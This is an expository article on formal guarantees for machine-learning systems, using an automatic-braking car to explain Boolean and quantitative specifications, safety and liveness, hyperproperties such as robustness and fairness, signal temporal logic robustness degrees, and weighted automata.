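# Formal guarantees for machine-learning systems: Boolean and quantitative specifications, worst-case and probabilistic guarantees, and how they compose

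## What a formal guarantee for a learned system states

A formal guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical bound, that a system meets a mathematical requirement in a described environment. Chip designers and software engineers have long used techniques called formal methods to obtain such guarantees. An engineer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must do, and a program called a verifier searches for a proof that the system does it.

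Learned systems get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, which makes every step of the procedure harder. The usual example is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) detects an obstacle in the camera image. The obstacle may be a pedestrian, but nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" precise enough to check the network against.

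### System, environment, property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property the system should have, Φ. The verifier must decide whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. The paper began as a white paper for a 2016 workshop, was revised in 2017 and 2020, and appeared in print in a further version in 2022.

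Their braking example comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A camera films the road, and a network detects obstacles in the images. A controller sets the acceleration and the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The car's movement changes what the camera films next, so the system and its environment form a closed loop. Φ requires that the distance to the obstacle ahead always stay above 5 metres.

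Whether that requirement holds depends on the system's traces. A trace records each step of one run of a system and its environment. Dreossi and colleagues write it as a sequence of triples (t, s(t), u(t)), which give the time and the system's state and input at that time. A simulator computes each new state from the previous state and input. A twenty-second approach, sampled ten times a second, gives about two hundred triples. The trace satisfies Φ if the distance exceeds 5 metres in every triple, and the system satisfies Φ in E if every trace that E allows satisfies Φ.

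*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which also studies a braking car, defines a component as a piece of the system with a fixed interface: inputs from and outputs to other components, sensor readings from the environment, and actions on it. The car has a perception component that estimates the distance, a control component that turns the estimate into a throttle signal, and an actuator that accelerates or brakes. Each can have its own contract, a guarantee that holds under a stated assumption. If engineers retrain the network, they then need to recheck only the perception component.

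### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A verifier that finishes returns either a proof that Φ holds or a counterexample, meaning an input or a trace that violates Φ. Often it does not finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which every task consists of a network, a property of its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. It had more difficulty with six image classifiers trained specifically to have provable properties. Given 1,000 seconds per task, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, including 14 per cent of the tasks for one of the networks.

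In the contest, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The large penalty reflects how much the field values soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true property. Neither implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that looks for counterexamples for a minute and accepts the property if it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because a true property has no counterexamples. But it also accepts false properties whose counterexamples it missed, so it is not sound.

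Completeness means that the verifier would prove every true claim of the kind it handles if it had enough time, which a timed competition does not test. A method that draws its conclusions from random samples cannot be sound in the strict sense, so for such a method soundness means that it accepts a false claim no more often than its stated confidence allows.

Soundness is hard to check from outside. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly simple way to confirm that no counterexample exists. The contest therefore includes tasks with known answers, such as logic puzzles encoded as networks, and others in which the designers hid counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. Even among highly ranked tools, Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, that were incorrect or lacked the required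 counterexample, and one such result from the winner.

### How learning strains each input

The system model S is hard to verify even when all the network's weights are available in a file, partly because of size. The networks that Seshia and colleagues used for the braking car have up to 60 million parameters, and a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1000×600×3) values, a number with more than four million digits and far too many to test one by one. Some systems also keep learning after their release, so a proof about last month's network may not apply to this month's.

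Verifiers usually prove facts about the network as a function on real numbers, but the computer in the car works with rounded ones, so a proof about S covers the real car only as far as S matches what the car computes. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were sabotaged on purpose; in an ordinary network, rounding will probably matter only where the margin is already thin.

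It is hard to know what to include in the environment model E. An engineer can completely describe the fixed interface between a device driver and its operating system, but nobody can list everything on a road that might matter to a car. One option is to over-approximate by letting E contain every behaviour that could occur and many that could not. A proof against such a model is safe to rely on. But if the model lets the car in front do anything at all, it will contain crashes that no brakes could prevent, and the verifier will report many spurious failures. The alternative is a probability distribution over behaviours. Seshia and colleagues warn that its parameters are only estimates from data, so the model needs to include its own uncertainty. An environment model can also combine the two approaches, using probabilities where data support them and a plain set of possibilities elsewhere.

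Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, a preprint published in 2021, went further and replaced the environment with data. Formal methods traditionally check whether E, M ⊨ P (model M has property P in environment E). Wing proposed checking whether D, M ⊨ P, where M is the learned model and D describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. P might be robustness, fairness, privacy or, less tractably, interpretability. Requiring P under all possible data distributions is too strong, since a model is only meant to work on those that the real world produces, and Wing left open how to characterize them. Any description of unseen data also rests on assumptions, quite possibly the same ones used to build M, so the reasoning risks being circular. Wing (2025), in a lecture also titled *Trustworthy AI*, still listed how to specify unseen data as an open question.

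Wing also calls the learned model inherently probabilistic, which is easy to take too literally. A trained detector with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image, apart from rounding differences, so the randomness is mostly in which images arrive, and therefore in D or E.

The remaining element is the property Φ, which defines correct output from the network. A classical specification of it would require a formal definition of each kind of road user, which Seshia and colleagues consider extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Developers instead have images that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and often these labels are the only specification. They give the right answer only for the images in the collection, whereas a formal specification separates correct from incorrect behaviour on every input.

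The 5-metre rule avoids the problem by applying the requirement to the whole car instead of the network. Distance is a physical quantity, and the rule can cover any obstacle without specifying what kind it is. American regulators took a similar approach. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the federal rule, requires that the car brake automatically and not collide with a "pedestrian test mannequin" built to a published design. The rule also specifies the environment: a dry and nearly level road, no rain or fog, a temperature between 0 and 40 °C, and light of at least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux. Light levels at dusk and on many lit streets at night fall between those two limits. Everything in the requirement is measurable, but meeting it does not guarantee that the car will avoid a person crossing in the rain.

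Even this narrower requirement is proving hard to meet. The rule applies to new cars from September 2029, but in November 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed delaying it until 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

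Specifications remain scarce for learned components in general. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the "specification bottleneck" first among the challenges, and suggests having large AI models draft requirements for people and consistency checkers to vet. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) substitutes a set-valued description of what the perception module may output. Researchers fit this description to data and can then verify the rest of the system against it. But they check only empirically that the real module stays within the description, so a proof that uses it depends on an unproved assumption.

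### Two questions, four kinds of guarantee

A formal guarantee for a learned system involves two separate choices. The specification can assign each trace a truth value or a number, and the guarantee can cover every trace that E allows or a stated share of the traces drawn from E. Discussions of learned systems tend to merge these choices by contrasting "logical" guarantees, which are true or false and always hold, with "statistical" ones, which involve numbers and usually hold.

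A Boolean specification returns a truth value, while a quantitative one returns a number, such as a cost, a reward or a margin. A worst-case guarantee holds for everything the environment model allows, and a probabilistic guarantee holds with at least a stated probability, under a stated source of randomness. Either kind of specification can be combined with either kind of guarantee. In the table, τ is a trace and c(τ) is its cost, here the speed at which the car hits the obstacle (zero if it does not).

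| | Worst-case guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean specification | In every run, the gap stays above 5 m. (τ ⊨ Φ for all τ) | With probability at least 99.9%, the gap stays above 5 m. (Pr[τ ⊨ Φ] ≥ 0.999) |
| Quantitative specification | In every run, the impact speed is at most 9 m/s. (c(τ) ≤ 9 for all τ) | With probability at least 99.99%, the impact speed is at most 5 m/s. (Pr[c(τ) ≤ 5] ≥ 0.9999) |

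One car can have a probabilistic guarantee for the Boolean requirement and a worst-case guarantee for the cost. Suppose it approaches a stationary vehicle at no more than 20 m/s (72 km/h). The brakes take hold at most half a second after the network reports the obstacle, and then slow the car by at least 8 m/s². At worst the car covers 10 metres before braking begins and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so to keep a gap above 5 metres it needs the report at a distance of more than 40 metres. Suppose also that the report comes at more than 40 metres in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches, and never at less than 30 metres. The Boolean requirement then holds with probability at least 99.9 per cent. In the worst case, a report at 30 metres leaves 20 metres for braking, so the car never hits the obstacle faster than √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) ≈ 8.9 m/s.

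Filling in the bottom right cell would also require knowing how often the report comes later than about 33.5 metres, because the impact speed then exceeds 5 m/s. The calculations need only school physics, so all the difficulty lies in the assumptions about the network.

The rows of the table are less separate than the columns. A limit on a quantity, such as "impact speed at most 9 m/s", is true or false of any trace, so it is a Boolean specification. The number adds an ordering, which lets a verifier search for the lowest limit it can prove and an engineer tell a scrape from a crash. The columns differ in what they need from E. A worst-case guarantee needs only a set of possible behaviours, while a probabilistic one needs a distribution and may mean little on roads where that distribution is wrong.

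Regulation already mixes these forms. The American standard forbids collisions and also limits false alarms. In its false-activation tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. This rule limits a number and allows no exceptions within the test conditions, although in practice the evidence will come from a finite set of test runs. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks instead that the car never get closer than x metres to the one in front "in at least y% of cases with z confidence". The requirement on each run is Boolean and the guarantee is probabilistic, with y as the probability. The confidence z describes the statistical procedure used to test the car. At 95 per cent confidence, if many manufacturers ran such test campaigns, up to one in twenty campaigns could be expected to certify a y that is too high.

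## Boolean specifications: requirements that are true or false

A Boolean specification classifies every conceivable trace as allowed or forbidden, so it amounts to a set of allowed traces. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a trace as an infinite sequence of states (if a run ends, its last state repeats forever) and define a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

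This turns questions of logic into questions about sets. Two requirements together allow only the traces that both allow, so "and" is intersection. A stronger requirement is a smaller set. Every trace that keeps the gap above 6 metres also keeps it above 5, so a proof of the 6-metre rule also proves the 5-metre rule. Removing traces from the system also preserves its properties. If a design leaves open whether the brakes deliver 8 or 9 m/s², and the engineer settles on 9, the finished car has fewer possible traces than the design had, so it keeps every property of the design.

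Engineers often write such sets in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The formula □p ("always p") holds if p holds at the current step and every later one. The formula ◇p ("eventually p") holds if p holds at the current step or some later one. The formula p U q ("p until q") holds if q holds at the current step or some later one and p holds at every step until then. The 5-metre rule is □(gap > 5). A variant, □(car moving ⇒ gap > 5), applies only while the car is moving, so a pedestrian can walk up to a stationary car without violating it.

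Even a short formula can allow behavior its author didn't intend. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* specifies how a car must approach a crosswalk on a road divided into cells. The car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop in an earlier cell. The pedestrian rule is equivalent to □(pedestrian ⇒ (car not in last cell ∨ speed = 0)). This formula allows a car that covers two cells in one time step to skip the last cell and drive onto the crosswalk, and the other two rules don't forbid it. Whether the car can do this depends on its top speed and the size of the cells, neither of which is in the formula.

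### Safety and liveness

The 5-metre rule is a safety property. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, any trace that violates a safety property does so by some identifiable step, and no continuation can repair the violation. Once the gap has shrunk to 4 metres, nothing the car does next can change the fact that it broke the rule. No finite beginning of a trace can rule out a liveness property. An example is "◇ the car reaches its destination", since a car that has stood still for an hour may still arrive.

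Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The gap stays above 5 metres until the car has stopped" requires that the gap never falls to 5 metres before the car stops (safety) and that the car eventually stops (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part, C, is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part, L, contains all traces except those in C but outside P, so C and L intersect in exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning of a trace has a continuation in L. If some beginning had none, all its continuations would lie in C but outside P, and removing them from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, contradicting the definition of C.

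A test drive can expose a violation of a safety property but not of a liveness property, because the car could still meet a liveness requirement after the test ends. Adding a deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety property. For example, "the car moves again within three seconds of the road clearing" is a safety property because a car that hasn't moved after three seconds has already violated it.

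Safety properties alone are also easy to satisfy in useless ways. For example, a parked car always keeps its distance from a wall. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, which studies cruise control, mentions "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and excludes it with a soft requirement that any correction interfere as little as possible. Badithela's rules exclude such solutions with hard requirements that forbid stopping when there is no pedestrian.

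### Formulas for networks

A network that classifies single images has very short traces, an input followed by an output, so its specifications rarely need temporal operators. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to establish for networks and classified them by meaning and by whether a single trace can violate them. The table gives simplified versions of the main properties, where f is the network and x and x′ are inputs.

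| Property | Formula | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output condition | for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) | one |
| Local robustness at x₀ | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀) | one, if f(x₀) is known |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′: x ⪯ x′ ⇒ f(x) ⪯ f(x′) | two |
| Global robustness | for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) | two |
| Individual fairness | for all x, x′ that differ only in sensitive attributes: f(x) = f(x′) | two |

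Input-output conditions are the network version of preconditions and postconditions in programming. They work well when the inputs are meaningful numbers. If a network controlled the brakes and took speed and distance as inputs, an engineer could require full braking whenever the speed is 20 m/s and the distance is at most 42 metres. Monotonicity suits the same kind of network. For example, at equal speed, a nearer obstacle should never produce weaker braking. Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of a loan application, where a higher income, all else being equal, should never turn an approval into a refusal.

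Local robustness is the usual choice for images, where individual pixels mean very little. It requires the network to give the same answer for x₀ and for every image within a distance ε of it. This only requires consistency, so a network that misses the pedestrian in x₀ and in every image within ε of it is still locally robust at x₀. The survey's formula can be used to rule this out by specifying a set of forbidden outputs, such as every label except the correct one, but then somebody has to supply the correct label for x₀.

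Fairness has several competing definitions, and many do not fit the table. Demographic parity requires the probability of an outcome to be independent of the sensitive attributes, so it is a property of a whole population and no single pair of people can violate it. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision with a different sensitive attribute, so it needs a causal model of how that attribute affects the person's other attributes.

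### Properties that compare two runs

Suppose a network reports a pedestrian in one image and a clear road in another that differs by a few pixels. Together the two runs violate global robustness, but neither does alone, because each would be acceptable if the other had come out differently. A set of allowed traces therefore can't express the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, defined a hyperproperty as a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of traces. Security researchers needed the idea first, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on how its output would have changed if the secret had been different. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reviews the logics since developed for specifying hyperproperties and counts robustness as a hyperproperty.

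Unlike a trace property, a hyperproperty can hold for a system and fail once some of the system's traces are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer learns nothing about it. If the first two options are removed, the system has fewer traces but always reveals the secret. This cannot happen with the three two-run properties in the table. They are two-safety properties, which means that a single pair of finite traces is enough to show a violation, and removing traces cannot create such a pair.

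A verifier can also reduce a two-safety property to an ordinary safety property by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one system, though it must then analyze a network twice the size. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) does this for small classifiers with up to 50 neurons.

Before they could do so, they had to change the definition, because hardly any useful network is globally robust as the table defines it. Any two images can be connected by a chain of images, each within ε of the one before. Global robustness requires each neighbouring pair in the chain to have the same label, so the network must give every image the same label. Individual fairness has the same problem once it allows a small tolerance in a continuous attribute such as income.

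One repair, which *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) presents, gives the network an additional output that means "not robust here". Athavale and colleagues instead apply the requirement only where the network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any label, exceeds a threshold κ. The network may then change its answer near a boundary, provided it is unsure there. (This confidence is a number the network computes, and has nothing to do with the confidence of a statistical test.)

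For a network trained on German credit data, they found counterexamples to robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. They also proved it fair with respect to gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, in about ten seconds each. A network trained on the COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants and reoffending, did worse. Changing only gender could change its prediction at every confidence threshold they tried. For ethnicity, they found a counterexample at 0.99 and, after nearly three hours, a proof at 0.999. The proof covers only predictions made with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, which may be a small fraction of the predictions about real defendants.

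### Specifying the car instead of the camera

None of these formulas defines a pedestrian. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, builds a logic for accuracy, robustness and fairness, with pedestrian detection as the running example, but grants that a basic statement such as "this image shows a panda" has no mathematical definition. Formulas in this logic are true or false of a dataset, so "the classifier fails at most 5 per cent of the time" can be tested on labelled examples.

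*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* proposes starting from a requirement on the whole car, such as the 5-metre rule, and working out what the perception component must do for the car to satisfy it.

Dreossi and colleagues first analyse the car twice, once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong. For example, a car might approach a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s for twenty seconds. With a perfect classifier and the brakes assumed earlier (a half-second delay, then 8 m/s²), the car keeps the gap above 5 metres if it starts more than 40 metres away. With an always-wrong classifier, it never brakes and covers 400 metres, so it is safe only if it starts more than 405 metres away. The network's classifications therefore affect safety only if the car starts between those distances. They then search the corresponding images for misclassifications that cause a violation.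 As Seshia, Desai and colleagues acknowledge, engineers can use this to decide where to look for counterexamples, but it is not yet a specification of the network.

A specification follows if the controller is simple enough. Let d be the true distance and d̂ the network's estimate. The camera takes ten frames a second, and the controller brakes at the first frame in which d̂ is at most 50 metres, then keeps braking until the car stops. The specification must limit how far d̂ can exceed d so that the car still obeys the 5-metre rule.

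At speed v, the car travels 0.5v metres before the brakes take hold and v²/16 metres while braking, and it must have more than 5 metres left. If the network never overestimates by more than e, every frame with d ≤ 50 − e triggers the brakes. The car moves 0.1v metres between frames, so if it starts farther away than 50 − e, the first such frame comes when d is still greater than 50 − e − 0.1v. The rule therefore holds if

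50 − e − 0.1v ≥ 0.5v + v²/16 + 5, or e ≤ 45 − 0.6v − v²/16.

The controller tolerates an overestimate of 8 metres at 20 m/s and almost 33 metres at 10 m/s. Above about 22.5 m/s (81 km/h), the bound is negative, so even a perfect estimate does not ensure the required gap. The engineers then need to change the controller rather than retrain the network.

An estimate that is too low only makes the car brake sooner, which the 5-metre rule permits. Suppose a second requirement forbids braking for anything more than 70 metres away. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the two requirements together only need d̂ to be at most 50 when d is between 40 and 42 metres, and above 50 when d is more than 70. The first range is enough because the car moves at most 2 metres between frames, so at least one frame must fall within it. At all other distances, the estimate can be wrong by any amount. Accuracy averaged over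 all distances, which a developer would normally report, is therefore a poor guide to whether a network meets both requirements.

Derived constraints can take other forms. *Pacti* (2023) calculates the detection rates that a vehicle's perception component needs from the required probability that the vehicle behaves safely. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) discusses methods that compute the weakest sufficient assumption about a learned component, and applies the general idea to aircraft that land by camera. Such constraints may also be unreadable to people, but a verifier can still check them.

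This reply removes the need to define a correct answer for every image, but it is still difficult to say which images the car will meet. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* separates two conditions on a set of permitted estimates: correctness, which means that any estimates within the set keep the whole system safe, and conformance, which means that the real network's estimates stay within the set. The calculation above establishes correctness for the braking car. Conformance is a claim about every image of an obstacle 41 metres away, and nobody can define that set of images any better than they can define a pedestrian. Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggest describing scenes by meaningful features, such as positions and road layout, and using a renderer to turn each description into an image. The claim then becomes a formula about all scenes of a certain kind, but the formula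 covers real images only as accurately as the renderer reproduces them.

### Mining specifications from data

Engineers who cannot write a specification can try to infer one from recorded behaviour, an approach called specification mining. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend it and note that it can also draw on human demonstrations. In a simple version, the engineer supplies a template with an unknown constant, such as □(gap ≥ c), and a program finds the largest c for which the formula holds in every recording. If the smallest gap in a thousand recorded approaches is 6.2 metres, the result is □(gap ≥ 6.2).

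If another car then comes within 6 metres, either it has done something wrong or the thousand recordings happened to contain no such approach, and the formula doesn't show which. Many other specifications fit the same recordings, from the set that contains only the recorded traces to the set of all traces, so the result depends mostly on the choice of template. A mined rule also reflects the habits of the recorded drivers, so if they tailgate, it will permit tailgating.

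Liveness properties are harder to mine from recordings than safety properties. A recording can refute a proposed safety property, but every finite recording has some continuation that satisfies any given liveness property, so all liveness properties fit all recordings equally well. Mining a two-run property requires pairs of recordings that are alike in the right respects, which ordinary driving rarely produces.

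The cruise-control experiments in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* give some idea of how much gaps in a mined specification can affect safety. The researchers trained a second network on data to infer which true states could lie behind each perception estimate, and made the car respond to the most dangerous of them. They tested this in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 and failed in 12, and the researchers attribute the failures to places where the mined specification did not match the perception module. The car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average in the corrected scenarios, so the successes did not come from excessive braking.

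### What a truth value leaves out

A car that stops 5.1 metres from an obstacle satisfies the 5-metre rule, and so does one that stops 50 metres away. A developer who sees only "true" for both can't tell that worn tyres or a slightly slower network would have made the first car break the rule. Some temporal logics also define a margin, called the robustness degree, which would show how close the first car came to breaking it.

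The rule also treats all violations alike. Stopping at 4.9 metres, hitting the obstacle at 8.9 m/s and hitting it at 20 m/s all count as "false", although the faster collision has five times the energy of the slower one. This matters most when a violation is unavoidable. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, braking reduces the impact speed to about 15.5 m/s but cannot prevent the collision. Every trace the car can still produce violates the rule, so the rule alone gives no reason to brake.

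Requirements can also conflict. With perfect perception, Badithela's car can stop for every pedestrian and never stop when there is none. With a real detector, settings that miss fewer pedestrians tend to raise more false alarms, which can make the car stop where it must not. Badithela finds that even in simple examples, maximizing the share of pedestrians detected might not make the whole system safer. The combined specification is false if either rule fails, so a missed pedestrian and a stop for a shadow count as equally bad.

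Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry cite rulebooks, which arrange specifications in a hierarchy, as one way to compare such failures. An engineer could rank the rule about pedestrians above the rule about needless stops, and then prefer the car that breaks only the lower-ranked rule. Applied strictly, however, that ranking would justify any number of needless stops for the smallest reduction in risk to a pedestrian, even though needless stops can cause rear-end collisions.

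## Quantitative specifications: costs, rewards and margins

A quantitative specification is a function that gives every trace a number. For the braking car, the number might be the smallest gap to the obstacle, the impact speed or the average time the brakes take to respond. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) allows any suitably ordered set of values, so one can ask whether a trace's value is at least v. For the smallest gap and v = 5 metres, this is the 5-metre rule, except that a gap of exactly 5 metres also passes. If the only values are 0 and 1, the function is a Boolean specification.

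### The robustness degree of a formula

Signal temporal logic adapts linear temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Its predicates are basic statements of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the current state and the value of f is the predicate's margin. For example, "gap at least 5 metres" becomes gap − 5 ≥ 0. The temporal operators have time limits, so an engineer can require a condition to hold at every step from a to b steps ahead.

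*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) gives rules for calculating a number ρ(φ, k) for any formula φ at any step k, starting from the predicates and working outwards.

| Formula | Value at step k |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) at step k |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, k) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) |
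| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) |
| always φ, from a to b steps ahead | the smallest ρ(φ, j) for j from k + a to k + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b steps ahead | the largest ρ(φ, j) for j from k + a to k + b |
| φ until ψ, from a to b steps ahead | the largest value, over j from k + a to k + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, j) and the lowest ρ(φ, i) for i from k to j |

The minimum suits "and" because a conjunction is only as secure as its weakest part, and "always" is a long "and" over time. Likewise, "eventually" is a long "or", so only its best step counts. The result is the robustness degree. (Lindemann and Dimarogonas call it "space robustness" and keep "robustness degree" for the exact distance that it estimates.)

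Suppose a car brakes behind a slower vehicle, which then pulls away. The car must always stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle and must eventually slow to 0.2 m/s or less.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Distance − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 − speed | −7.8 | −4.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The smallest distance margin is 0.5, so "always at least 5" has a robustness degree of 0.5. The largest speed margin is 0.2, so "eventually at most 0.2" has a robustness degree of 0.2. The robustness degree of the conjunction is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

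### What the number guarantees

A trace satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the trace may do either. The size of ρ is a tolerance, because the formula has the same truth value on any other trace that differs from this one by less than |ρ| at every step. In the example, the truth value stays the same if every distance error is below 0.2 metres and every speed error is below 0.2 m/s.

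The result about size requires that when the state changes by r, no predicate's margin changes by more than r. If several numbers each change by at most r, their minimum and maximum also change by at most r, so ρ does too, and a change smaller than |ρ| cannot take it past zero. Writing the distance predicate as 10 × (gap − 5) ≥ 0 would break this condition. The predicate would be true in the same states as before, but the specification "always at least 5" would now have a robustness degree of 5, even though an error of 0.6 metres at step 3 would still falsify the specification.

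Even when the condition holds, the robustness degree ρ can be smaller than the actual tolerance. For example, "the gap is at least 5 metres or at most 6 metres" is true for every gap, so no disturbance can make it false, but its robustness degree at 5.5 metres is only 0.5 metres.

The guarantee also covers only the sampled steps. At 20 m/s and ten samples a second, the car moves 2 metres between samples, far enough to break the rule unobserved. Timing errors are a separate problem. In *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications*, Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues (2014) describe a system that must grant a request within 5 time units, so a grant after exactly 5 units is correct but any further delay makes it incorrect. Lindemann and Dimarogonas mention a second measure, time robustness, for such timing shifts.

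### Metres against metres per second

The conjunction's value of 0.2 came from comparing 0.5 metres with 0.2 metres per second, which makes no physical sense. If the engineer records speed in km/h, the limit and the best speed margin both become 0.72 km/h. The minimum is then 0.5, set by the distance. The car has behaved the same way, but its score and apparent weak point have changed. The change of units cannot change the score's sign, because multiplying a margin by a positive constant preserves the margin's sign.

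One remedy is to divide each margin by the largest error the engineer expects in that quantity. If the distance can be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.1 m/s, the scaled margins are 0.5 and 2, and the conjunction scores 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that the verdict is certain to hold only if each error is less than half its expected maximum. A score above 1 means that no expected error can change the verdict. The scales still depend on the engineer's judgement, and changing them can change which car design gets the highest score.

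Taking the minimum also discards everything except the worst step. A car that stays at 5.5 metres throughout scores the same as one that comes that close for a moment. Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with an average, mainly because this makes it easier to compute the best control inputs. But the sign then no longer shows whether the formula is true. If the distance at step 3 had been 4 metres, the average distance margin would have been 2.6, even though the car had broken the rule. They add separate constraints to exclude such traces. (Smooth versions of the minimum, which developers use in training losses, can cause similar trouble.)

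### Weighted automata

Some costs, such as fuel or brake wear, accumulate over a trip. Formulas describe these costs badly, but a weighted automaton can define them. It has a finite number of states and reads the trace one observation at a time. Each observation triggers a transition to a next state, and each transition has a numerical weight. A value function then turns the infinite sequence of weights into one number. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) calls these machines "quantitative automata" and studies several value functions, including the smallest weight, the largest weight, the long-run average and the discounted sum.

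For example, an automaton could assign a weight of 3 whenever the car starts to brake and 1 to each further step of braking. It needs two states to track whether the car was already braking. Suppose the car cruises for one step, brakes for two, cruises for one, brakes for one and then never brakes again. The weights are 0, 3, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0 and so on. The largest weight is 3. The long-run average is 0, because the total weight is finite and the trace is infinite. The discounted sum multiplies the weight at step n, counting from 0, by λⁿ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, so earlier steps count more. With λ = 0.9, the sum is 2.7 + 0.81 + 1.97, or about 5.5.

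The choice of value function also affects what software can check. After simplifying an automaton, an engineer will want to confirm that the new one gives every trace the same value as the old one. Algorithms can check this when a trace's value is its largest weight, but no algorithm can do so in general when the value is the long-run average of the weights.

### Quantitative safety and liveness

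A finite execution can refute a Boolean safety property but not a liveness property. Henzinger and colleagues extend this distinction to specifications that assign each trace a number. Their hypothetical "ghost monitor" observes a trace and tracks which values are still possible. A specification is safe if the monitor can reject every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many steps, and co-safe if it can do the same for false claims of the form "the value is at most v".

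The smallest gap on a trip is safe for the same reason as the 5-metre rule: a single step with a gap below v refutes the claim "at least v". The longest braking delay is co-safe, because a single delay of 0.7 seconds refutes the claim that the longest delay is at most 0.5 seconds. It is not safe, because a false claim that the longest delay is at least 2 seconds can never be refuted while such a delay could still occur. For a cost, the claim to check is usually "at most v", so co-safety is the more useful property.

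The average braking delay is neither safe nor co-safe, because whatever the first million delays were, later ones can still bring the long-run average to any value. It is live, which means that for every trace whose value is below the maximum, there is a false claim of the form "the value is at least v" that no finite prefix of the trace refutes. No test drive, however long, can refute a claim about this average without a further assumption, such as that future delays will resemble past ones.

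Boker and colleagues prove that these definitions agree with the Boolean ones. If any two values can be compared, a specification is safe exactly when "the value is at least v" is a Boolean safety property for every v. Every specification is also the minimum of a safety part and a liveness part, just as every Boolean property is the intersection of the two. The safety part's value on a trace is the limit of the best values still possible after each finite beginning of the trace.

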